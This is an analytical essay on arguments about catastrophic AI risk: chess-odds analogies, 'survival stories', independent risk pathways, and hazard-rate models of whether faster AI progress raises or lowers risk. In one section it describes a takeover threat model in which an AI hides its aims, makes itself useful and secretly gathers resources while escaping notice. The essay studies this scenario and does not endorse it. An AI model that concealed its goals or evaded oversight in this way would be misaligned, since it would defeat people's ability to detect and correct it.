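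In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 to the chess engine Leela Chess Zero when it started without a knight, according to *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025). These were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes for all their moves. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman) reports that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 when the engine started without a rook. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes an even larger handicap, in which the engine started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. The elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won a series of blitz games 20–14 with this handicap, but none of the other titled players who tried managed an even score.

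People do much better against chess engines when they have longer to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives grandmaster Awonder Liang's results against the engine when it started without a knight. Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games at the fastest speed, but won one and drew three of the four slower games.

At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, the chess engine Leela played without one of its rooks against people rated between 1900 and 2463, who had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move. Leela still won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, and everyone who beat it played almost perfectly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that the engine performed about 600 rating points worse in these long games than in blitz against top grandmasters. Under the rating formula, a player rated 600 points below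 an opponent gets about 3% of the points, so more thinking time can turn a lopsided match into an even one.

titotal was right that enough material beats skill, since almost anyone could defeat an engine that had only a king. But the experiment greatly underestimated how much material people need, because nobody had designed Stockfish for such games. Evaluators could make the same mistake with AI if they judged how well a system could compete against people by testing one that its developers had trained for something else.

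### Intelligence and power

Nobody knows how large an advantage people would need to win a conflict with a superintelligence. They would start with the armies, factories and power stations, and could disconnect the computers running the AI. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says that AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program, could certainly beat all the world's grandmasters working together, but still concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

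Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Some researchers define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and by that definition any superintelligence is powerful. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a critic can still ask why we should expect an AI that excels at mathematics and programming to become superintelligent in that sense.

MIRI replies that intelligence produces technology, and that better technology wins wars. It imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, and compares a conflict with them to one between a modern army and an army from the eleventh century. MIRI says this nation would make about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. At that speed, a week would contain about two hundred years of thinking, but the scientists would make that much progress only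 if experiments and construction sped up as much as thought. MIRI acknowledges that they might not, though it expects a fast thinker to need fewer experiments.

A better reply is that an intelligent AI wouldn't start a fight while it was weak. Chess players know from the first move that they are opponents, and one who starts without a queen has to play on without it. An AI could instead cooperate with people, make itself useful and secretly gather resources. One commenter on titotal's essay finds it implausible that a smarter-than-human AI would go to war at a huge disadvantage, since even a person in its position would choose a better plan. MIRI adds that people build AI to use it, so they will give it the access it needs.

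This reply also assumes that the AI hides its aims while people can still stop it, that people fail to notice, and that they let it acquire enough resources to win. These are steps in a threat model, and researchers can investigate some of them, for example by measuring how often monitoring catches AI systems that conceal what they are doing. The chess argument was supposed to predict the outcome without describing the path, but it answers the objection about power only by describing part of that path.

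Skill also matters less when chance has a large effect. Another commenter on titotal's essay notes that even someone much smarter than a meteorologist would struggle to forecast the weather a year from now any better. The same could be true of a single struggle for world domination. In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader replies that an intelligent system could choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things, which is reasonable if such plans exist. A skilled player benefits more from many small contests than from one big one, so the chess argument is more convincing for a long competition than for a sudden coup.

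### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive AI, rather than how AI might destroy it. They start from a simple argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects to survive must reject one of those premises. The three philosophers describe four ways in which one could fail, and a difficulty with each:

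- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. But progress has been fast, companies are spending heavily, and AI can help to improve AI.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Every country would have to agree, even though each would benefit from carrying on.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity. Competition for resources and human attempts to control AI could both lead to conflict.
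- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable AI systems that aim to destroy humanity. More powerful systems require more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deliberately don't consider whether the destruction would come from weapons, a virus or a gradual loss of economic power.

Humanity needs only one of the four stories to succeed. The probability of destruction is therefore the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance of success, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. Under the same assumption, a 10% chance for each story gives about 66%, and a 90% chance gives 0.01%. A ninefold difference in confidence in each story thus changes the final estimate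 by a factor of more than 6,500.

Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to justify a total risk below 5%. If there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75% chance of success to keep the risk under 5%. These figures cover the next few thousand years. Destruction here also includes a drastic fall in population or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so the figures can't be compared directly with forecasts of extinction this century.

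The method is useful because optimists have to state what they are relying on to prevent disaster. A critic may find every disaster story far-fetched without having asked whether a global ban or perfect monitoring is any more plausible.

The total also depends on how the stories are divided. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would reduce 6.25% to about 3%, while combining alignment and oversight into one story with a 50% chance would raise 6.25% to 12.5%, even though nothing about AI has changed. The total is informative only if the estimate for each story comes from evidence. Assigning 50% out of ignorance fails here for the same reason it does with Alexander's bloxors.

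The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks an explanation of how the bad outcome would come about is indeed missing. In a published commentary, Dung describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to people, in which each prevents the others from taking over. Individual humans are in a similar position today, since none can destroy humanity alone and a large group would find it hard to organise to do so.

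Dung concludes that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because adding an omitted story would lower the estimate. But a list of routes to destruction gives a lower bound, since adding an omitted route would raise it. Both bounds hold only if the estimates for the listed stories are accurate. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of those estimates must be wrong.

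Cappelen and colleagues accept in their reply that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing what might keep the friend away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for an unlisted reason, but that is unlikely. The comparison is too favourable to them, because people know why guests miss parties but have no experience of superintelligence.

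Another critic, Svarc, defends the alignment story in *Defending Alignment*, arguing that conflict needn't lead to destruction, since countries often have opposed aims without wiping one another out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they have comparable power, and that people might be unable to deter a much stronger AI. The premise about opposed aims is uncertain here too. Cappelen and colleagues are less certain that AI systems will seek power, and mention work suggesting that some traditional arguments for this fail if nothing is known about the systems' goals.

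Gradual harm is harder to fit into the model. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes a sudden catastrophe that someone causes on purpose from one that builds up slowly, as a financial crisis does. Before a crisis, banks become dependent on one another and keep too little cash, until a shock they could once have survived causes many of them to fail. AI might similarly weaken governments, companies and armies that come to rely on it. Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau wouldn't make humanity safe in that case, because the danger would come from widespread use of existing AI.

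Gradual harm also makes the cultural plateau less likely. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident is the most plausible cause of a ban, but a slowly weakening system may show few signs of trouble until it is close to collapse. Vredenburgh suggests looking for hidden weaknesses with something like central banks' stress tests.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that if relatively weak AI systems could cause extinction over hundreds of years, progress hasn't stopped at a technical plateau as they define it. This definition keeps their list intact but makes its first story much less likely, because scientific barriers would have to stop AI at a level where it couldn't destroy humanity even after centuries of use. Nobody can show that current systems are below that level.

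### Many independent risks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that countries shouldn't race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can act on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. One of their reasons is that AGI could lead to catastrophe in several ways. They call a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and list five:

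1. Misaligned AGI takes power from humanity.
2. A person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate the world.
3. A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
4. Rapid advances in AI cause one disruption after another until society collapses.
5. Competition pushes people to hand over more and more power to AI systems, even though each system does what its users intend.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that these risks depend on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Completely solving the alignment problem would remove only the first risk.

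This kind of argument depends heavily on whether the disaster stories are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a story has five steps, each with a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has a probability of 0.6^5, or 7.8%. If there are ten such stories and they are independent, the chance that none comes true is (1 − 0.078)^10, or about 45%. That leaves a 55% chance that at least one does, even though each is unlikely.

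The total is lower if the stories share steps. If every story requires the same first step, and that step has a 60% chance, the total can't be more than 60% however many stories there are. With ten stories, it is 45%. The table gives the totals if more of the five steps are shared and the rest are independent.

| Steps shared by all ten stories | Highest possible total | Chance that at least one comes true |
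|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 | 22% | 21% |
| 4 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 7.8% |

In the last row, the ten stories are effectively the same story. The limit can also be far lower than 60%. If every story requires AI to reach some level of capability, and someone thinks there is only a 2% chance that it ever will, then that person's total can't exceed 2%, however many stories there are.

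Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that all five of their risks depend on AI becoming much more capable. They accept this assumption for the sake of argument because the people who want to win the race to AGI believe it. That is a fair way to argue with supporters of a race, but it gives people who doubt that AGI is coming no reason to change their minds.

Unlike the first two risks, the third could worry even someone who thinks AGI is impossible. A country might attack a rival because its leaders wrongly believed that the rival was about to build AGI.

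Some of the risks may also be negatively correlated, according to the footnote. If AGI were easy to align, an AI takeover would be less likely, but obedient systems might be more useful to a dictator. When the events are unlikely, a negative correlation has little effect on the total risk. Two independent risks of 10% each give a 19% chance that at least one happens, and if they can't both happen, the chance is 20%. If they always happen together, it is only 10%. Overlooking a shared cause can therefore distort the total much more than overlooking a negative correlation.

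### Why detailed stories are persuasive

Adding a step to a story can never make it more likely, but people often think the longer story is more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the chance of a break for any reason, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first event includes the second.

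The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. A story about an AI that escapes from a laboratory and hijacks computers can be persuasive in the same way. The general claim that AI might somehow cause a disaster may be less convincing, although it is more likely to be true. Showing that a particular story wouldn't work may also make the general danger seem smaller than it is.

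Researchers have written few detailed accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Such accounts take a long time to write and will almost certainly get details wrong. Specialists will find mistakes in the parts they know about, and some readers will think those mistakes refute the whole concern. Researchers who expect AI to go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it may also feel that there is little to describe. Longer analyses are starting to appear, including *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which covers the risk from separate pathways and ways to make claims about existential risk testable.

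A detailed story can be valuable even if it is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, because it shows that at least one route is possible and lets people check whether several routes depend on the same step. Without some detail, nobody could tell whether ten warnings belonged in the first or last row of the table.

### The missing premise about speed

These arguments depend little on the speed of AI progress. According to MIRI, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing far better than any human in three days. If the training had taken thirty years, a human player would have had the same chance against the finished program. The survival-story calculation covers thousands of years and gives the same result whether extremely powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2930, unless the date changes the chance that one of the stories succeeds.

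The chess argument depends on premises about what AI can do and what it aims at. Capability is also central to the survival stories and the many-risks argument, but these do not always require an AI whose aims are opposed to ours. A dictator can misuse an AI that has no hostile aims, and institutions can become fragile without anyone intending it. In the case against racing, rapid progress is cited as a cause of only the fourth of the five risks, and that risk also depends on societies being unable to recover from one disruption before the next.

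*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* relies on speed much more directly. Its first premise is that AI will probably, in a short time, change every aspect of life more than anything has since humans first appeared. Its second is that people find it hard to steer rapid change, especially when powerful groups have different interests and the technology is new. It concludes only that AI could turn out very badly for humanity, without estimating how likely that is.

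The author's similarly modest recommendations include competent government, a better understanding of the technology, and peace. The author also speculates that people may need many AI systems wiser than themselves to get through the period. None of these is a restriction on AI. To justify a restriction with this argument, someone would have to show that slower progress makes a bad outcome less likely.

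## When faster progress raises the risk, and when it lowers it

Slowing a technology down makes it safer only if something useful happens in the extra time. Ten dangerous inventions spread over fifty years could do as much harm as the same ten in five years. Philosophers and economists have worked out when the spacing matters. Depending on the assumptions, they find that faster progress either raises the risk, as the argument from pace claims, or lowers it.

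### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball only through luck. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, he expects people would have destroyed many cities.

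If each ball has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in n draws is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for a hundred draws and 63% for a thousand. The calculation doesn't require knowing what a black ball looks like, so the urn suits people who worry about AI without a threat model.

But the formula depends only on the number of draws. A civilisation that draws a hundred balls in a decade has the same chance of finding a black one as a civilisation that takes a century. Drawing slowly postpones the disaster without making it less likely. Bostrom notes that many people would want the delay anyway, since they and their loved ones might no longer be alive when the disaster came.

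Pace affects the probability if the world changes between draws. If civilisation is getting better at handling black balls, Bostrom thinks it makes sense to delay the riskiest ones. The order of the draws matters too. A destructive technology leaves people vulnerable until they can afford a defence against it, so ideally the defence comes first. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy called differential technological development.

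Bostrom points out that this policy makes no sense with the original urn, because no one can predict a ball's colour before drawing it. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that give clues to their colour. Someone who argues only from pace has no such clues, so they can ask people to draw more slowly but can't say which balls to leave until later. Bostrom considers a general halt to invention unrealistic and thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. As with electricity, the argument from pace needs a reason to single out AI.

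### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard grows with the time spent at a given level of technological capability, while step hazard comes from each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People therefore have some reason to end a state risk quickly. A step risk creates no presumption for or against delay, and the article suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a step risk.

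AI could carry both step and state hazards. A new model might escape during its first tests, which would be a step hazard. Once a model is in use, each further month brings more chances of an accident, which is a state hazard. People also face background dangers, such as nuclear war, while they wait for AI that might reduce them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he judged the dangers of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

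A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened already. The probability of a catastrophe over a longer period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly less than H because a catastrophe in March rules out another in June.

### Ten steps at different speeds

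Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI developers increase capability in ten steps, finishing in ten months if each step takes one month and in sixty months if each takes six.

In the plain urn case, where each step has a hazard of 2%, H is 0.2 and the probability of catastrophe is 18% at both speeds.

Now suppose that safety research halves the hazard of a step every six months, so a step taken t months after the start has a hazard of 2% × 0.5^(t/6). At the slow pace, the first step has a hazard of 1%, the second 0.5%, and so on, for a total of about 0.02 and a probability of catastrophe of about 2%. At the fast pace, researchers have only ten months to work before the last step, so the total is 0.112 and the probability is about 11%.

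Going slowly loses its advantage if there is also a state hazard of 0.2% a month until the last step. It still reduces the step hazard by 0.092, but the extra fifty months add 0.1 of state hazard. The probability is now about 12% at the fast pace and 13% at the slow one. The two paces would be equally risky if the state hazard were about 0.18% a month, and below that the slow pace would be safer.

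Pace still matters despite the near tie. With a step every three months, the probability is about 10%, lower than at either of the other speeds. The early months of safety work remove the most hazard because there is more of it to remove, while each month of state hazard adds the same amount of risk.

The result also depends on what happens to the state hazard. The table shows one variation in which safety research reduces the state hazard as well, and another in which the state hazard continues after the last step.

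| Assumptions | A step every month | A step every three months | A step every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step hazard of 2% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Step hazard halves every six months | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| The same, plus a state hazard of 0.2% a month until the last step | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| The same, but the state hazard also halves every six months | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| State hazard stays at 0.2% and lasts until month 60 at every pace | 21% | 15% | 13% |

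In the last row, developers who finish early still face the state hazard, because they live with the finished technology for the remaining fifty months. Hurrying reduces state hazard only if living with the finished technology is safer than the development period. The example also keeps the state hazard the same at every level of capability. If more capable AI is more dangerous to have around, finishing early would be worse than the last row suggests.

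### The case that acceleration lowers the total risk

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually welcome faster technological progress. The simplest version of their argument runs as follows:

1. The danger in any year depends only on the level of technology.
2. Technology will pass through every level sooner or later.
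3. The hazard that people face at each level is the yearly hazard there multiplied by the time they spend there.
4. Moving faster shortens the time spent at each level, so it reduces the total hazard.

The cumulative hazard is H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA, where δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A and Ȧ is the speed of progress through that level. Doubling the speed at every level halves H.

Step 4 requires H to be finite, which means technology must eventually become safe enough. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping doesn't prevent it, because even a small constant hazard adds up. A society that halted progress while its hazard was 0.1% a year would have a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower, but people would face the nuclear standoffs again, and if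 they repeated the century often enough, one would presumably end in disaster.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a safer future because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, an extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for protection. The danger may first rise as new technologies arrive, then fall as society spends more on safety. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in economics. Faster growth makes society rich enough to protect itself sooner.

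In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. They measure the speed of this fall with a parameter γ, which must be above 1, and use 1.5 as a typical estimate from economics. They also assume that a richer society can always reduce the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all its additional income on safety.

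In their simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect is small because they set the present hazard at only 0.1% a year, so skipping a decade avoids little danger. They picked some of the numbers to make a clear graph, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't estimate how much acceleration would help.

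A commenter on a forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objects that speeding up may be a bad idea if current risk is low and peak risk is high enough. The objection holds if people can stop before risk peaks, or lower the peak by waiting. Within the model, it fails if society must eventually pass through the peak, because passing through it quickly is always safer.

The choice also depends on the time horizon. Suppose society could either accept a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each year indefinitely, or go through a dangerous period with a 20% chance of catastrophe and then be safe forever. Over the next century, the first option carries only a 1% risk, so someone who cares mainly about the next few generations would prefer it. Over a hundred thousand years, however, it makes catastrophe almost certain.

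### Safeguards on a different schedule

The result applies when every technology speeds up equally, but people who would restrict AI because of its rapid progress worry that AI capability is accelerating more than the means of controlling it.

Suppose a dangerous tool will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen, with a 1% risk of harm each year in between. The total risk over the five-year gap is about 5%. If all research goes twice as fast, the tool arrives in 5 years and the defence in 7.5, which halves the gap and roughly halves the risk. If the tool arrives in 5 years but the defence still takes fifteen, the gap grows to ten years and the risk to nearly 10%.

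Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of the same problem. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time and k sets the pace, and the hazard is proportional to technology divided by (1 + t)². The divisor represents safeguards that improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technology. If k is below 1, H is proportional to 1/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain. With a hazard that starts at 5% a year, the total risk is about 10% when k is 0.5 and 39% when k is 0.9.

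This is nearly a mathematical version of the argument from pace. It doesn't specify who does the harm or how. Its only assumptions are that capability makes the world more dangerous and that safeguards develop at a pace that doesn't depend on AI progress. The second assumption is plausible for legislation, treaties and the training of inspectors, which take time however good AI becomes. It is less plausible for technical safety research, because AI can help with that research and researchers may need more capable models before they can study those models' faults.

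Progress could also be dangerous because too much of it happens at once. Suppose evaluators can thoroughly examine one new model a month, and a thoroughly examined model has a hazard of 1%. If developers release two models a month, each gets half as much attention and has a hazard of 3%. Ten models then carry a total risk of about 26%, compared with 10% at one release a month.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this effect by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the monthly hazard by 2^ζ, but the same progress takes half as many months, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore raises the total hazard if ζ is above 1, lowers it if ζ is below 1, and makes no difference if ζ is exactly 1. In the example with the evaluators, ζ is about 2.6.

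Society may respond to faster progress by taking more precautions, which can make acceleration safe even if ζ is somewhat above 1. But in their model, one precaution reduces the danger of every experiment under way at the time. They say this is realistic for monitoring waste water for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. AI safety includes both kinds of precaution. Many developers can use the same method of detecting deception, but an evaluator who is testing one model can't test another at the same time.

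*Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from a newer version, which confirms that faster growth increases the danger of taking steps if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest speed may then be limited, but it is still above zero if there is any state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in the abstract of that version that the safest rate of growth "may easily be high". Their theory therefore doesn't support stopping for good, even where it supports slowing down.

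### Assuming that governments act sensibly

The hump-shaped curve depends on society choosing the right amount of protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also say they are not arguing against regulating the use of dangerous technologies, since earlier regulation is one of the main benefits they expect from growth.

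Thorstad also criticised an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner. According to a *Summary* of his criticism, the draft attributed risk to consumption, but Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from technology itself. He also doubts that more work on safety would be enough to control them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model withstands his criticism because technology directly raises the hazard in it. This change addresses his point about consumption, but the model still assumes that spending enough on safety will work.

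*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two ways greater wealth might not make people safer. Countries or companies might fail to coordinate. Or people might build values into powerful AI systems before realising that growing consumption is raising the risk, and then be unable to change those values.

Competition is another reason for doubt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. In a simplified version, each deployment has a probability p of causing a disaster that harms both sides by D, and otherwise the first to deploy wins a prize V. A side that deploys first expects (1 − p)V − pD. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −pD, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. The difference is (1 − p)V, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. In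 the model, both sides deploy earlier than would be best for everyone.

D cancels out only if each side thinks its rival will go ahead anyway and will be just as likely to cause a disaster. If waiting might persuade the rival to wait, or if a careful developer could deploy more safely than a careless one, D affects the decision again. Tan notes that another study, of the choice before a race begins, found that a large enough danger can make cooperation stable. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions. Given these models, we can't safely assume that competing companies have chosen the right speed, though the models don't show that AI is moving too fast.

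### Gan's model of safety research

The benefit of extra time depends on how much safety researchers can achieve in it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around this unknown. A company divides its compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard at any moment is:

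(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Knowledge therefore reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion, as in the fourth row of the table above. Raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard of every later model.

Gan applies the model to the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. Gan also mentions lower estimates from others, including 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, though these don't all cover the same period or outcome.

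The productivity of safety research is even less certain. Gan estimates it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats the regime as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce that cut, a month of safety research at the company's usual level must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. If the forecasters are too optimistic about the regime, this figure is too high.

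Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to limit the monthly danger and to keep any delay to a year or less, so that a rival couldn't catch up. The limit in the scenario is about 4.9% a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the danger from the final AI system would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Even if the company used all its compute for this research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, its usual 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, no rule can satisfy both conditions.

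The company can keep both by learning first and developing later. For a year, it uses all its compute for safety research and doesn't improve its AI. It then develops the AI as fast as it would have without the delay. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research.

The policy meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply. At exactly 69%, it leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. That isn't quite comparable with the 75% figure for full speed, which assumes fully productive research. On that assumption, the policy leaves a 2% probability. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and all of the value they would have received in the first two.

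Under this policy, the company goes through the dangerous stages at full speed. All of the reduction in risk comes from safety research before and during development. Gan's result therefore supports a delay used for safety work, but not the broader claim that slower progress is safer.

The policy also depends on lessons from weaker models still applying to stronger ones. If half of those lessons became useless as AI advanced, safety research would have to be more productive than the forecasters' judgments imply for the policy to work.

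### When a delay backfires

Gan gives a simple test for a short pause in which a company stops improving its AI and then carries on as before. The pause reduces the total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of staying with the current AI. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the total hazard by about 0.117. By month 16, a pause makes matters worse, because the current AI is already dangerous and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to prevent.

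If safety research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown also increases the risk. Cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7% would stretch the 18 months to 30 and raise the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Making the company do its research with much older AI models would raise it by about 17 points, because the delay would be greatest towards the end, when waiting is most dangerous.

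In Gan's model, a pause can reduce the risk even if nothing is learned during it. Compute keeps growing while the company waits, so the company later moves through the more dangerous stages faster. A twelve-month pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. This result assumes that step hazard is only proportional to speed. If faster progress overwhelms evaluators, as in the example above, the faster progress after the pause could be more dangerous than steady development.

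The best time for a pause also depends on how safety research changes as AI advances. If it becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time for a twelve-month pause is month 9. A pause then reduces the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also often favours a late pause, moving quickly to highly capable AI and then stopping briefly before full deployment. But he considers what would be best for people alive today, who will die of other causes if AI doesn't help them. In his introduction, he leaves the timing that would minimise existential risk for future work.

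### When pace is a reason to restrict AI

These models show that pace can be a reason for restriction even if nobody can describe how a catastrophe would happen. Several conditions have to hold:

- **The steps are dangerous.** More capable AI carries some chance of serious harm, by whatever route.
- **Time makes them safer.** Safeguards improve with the calendar, or examining many new systems at once makes each one more dangerous.
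- **The restriction leaves safety work going.** If a slowdown delays safeguards as much as capability, it only lengthens the dangerous period.
- **Waiting is less dangerous than hurrying.** The hazard that the delay removes is greater than the hazard that people face in the meantime, both from existing AI and from anyone who ignores the restriction.

Someone can argue for any of these without naming a specific threat, such as a botnet or a virus. But showing that capability is rising much faster than oversight isn't enough to establish them, because extra time might still achieve nothing, or waiting might be more dangerous than proceeding. Someone who argues from pace needs evidence that safety researchers and institutions are falling behind, and evidence about what they would do with another year.

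The size of the danger doesn't affect whether a pause passes Gan's test, as long as all the hazards change in proportion. If m × A is greater than w, it is still greater when A and w are both a hundred times smaller. People who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe could therefore agree that a particular delay would reduce it. They could disagree about the delay if waiting also means living longer with dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war, because a lower estimate of the danger from AI doesn't reduce those.

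The size of the danger does affect whether the delay is worth it. In Gan's scenario, an immediate twelve-month pause that moves capability researchers' compute to safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If the hazards were all small enough that the probability at full speed was 1%, the same pause would cut it to about 0.1%. Customers would wait an extra year for better AI in both cases, but the pause would lower the risk by 60 percentage points in the first and by less than one in the second. We can judge from the pace of progress that a delay would make people safer, but deciding how much to give up for it requires some estimate of how likely and how bad the harm would be.

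## Evidence on whether AI is outrunning safeguards and institutions

The argument from pace compares how fast AI capability grows with how fast people get better at controlling it. Researchers have measured capability in several ways, but they have measured control much less often, and seldom in units that allow a direct comparison.

### Faster progress in pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers track this stage by the model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting unseen text. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on part of its own code. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model at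 about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

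Much of the sevenfold difference comes from how slow the earlier period was. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The loss fell by an average of nearly 0.06 a year over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, and the recent rate is only about three times that.

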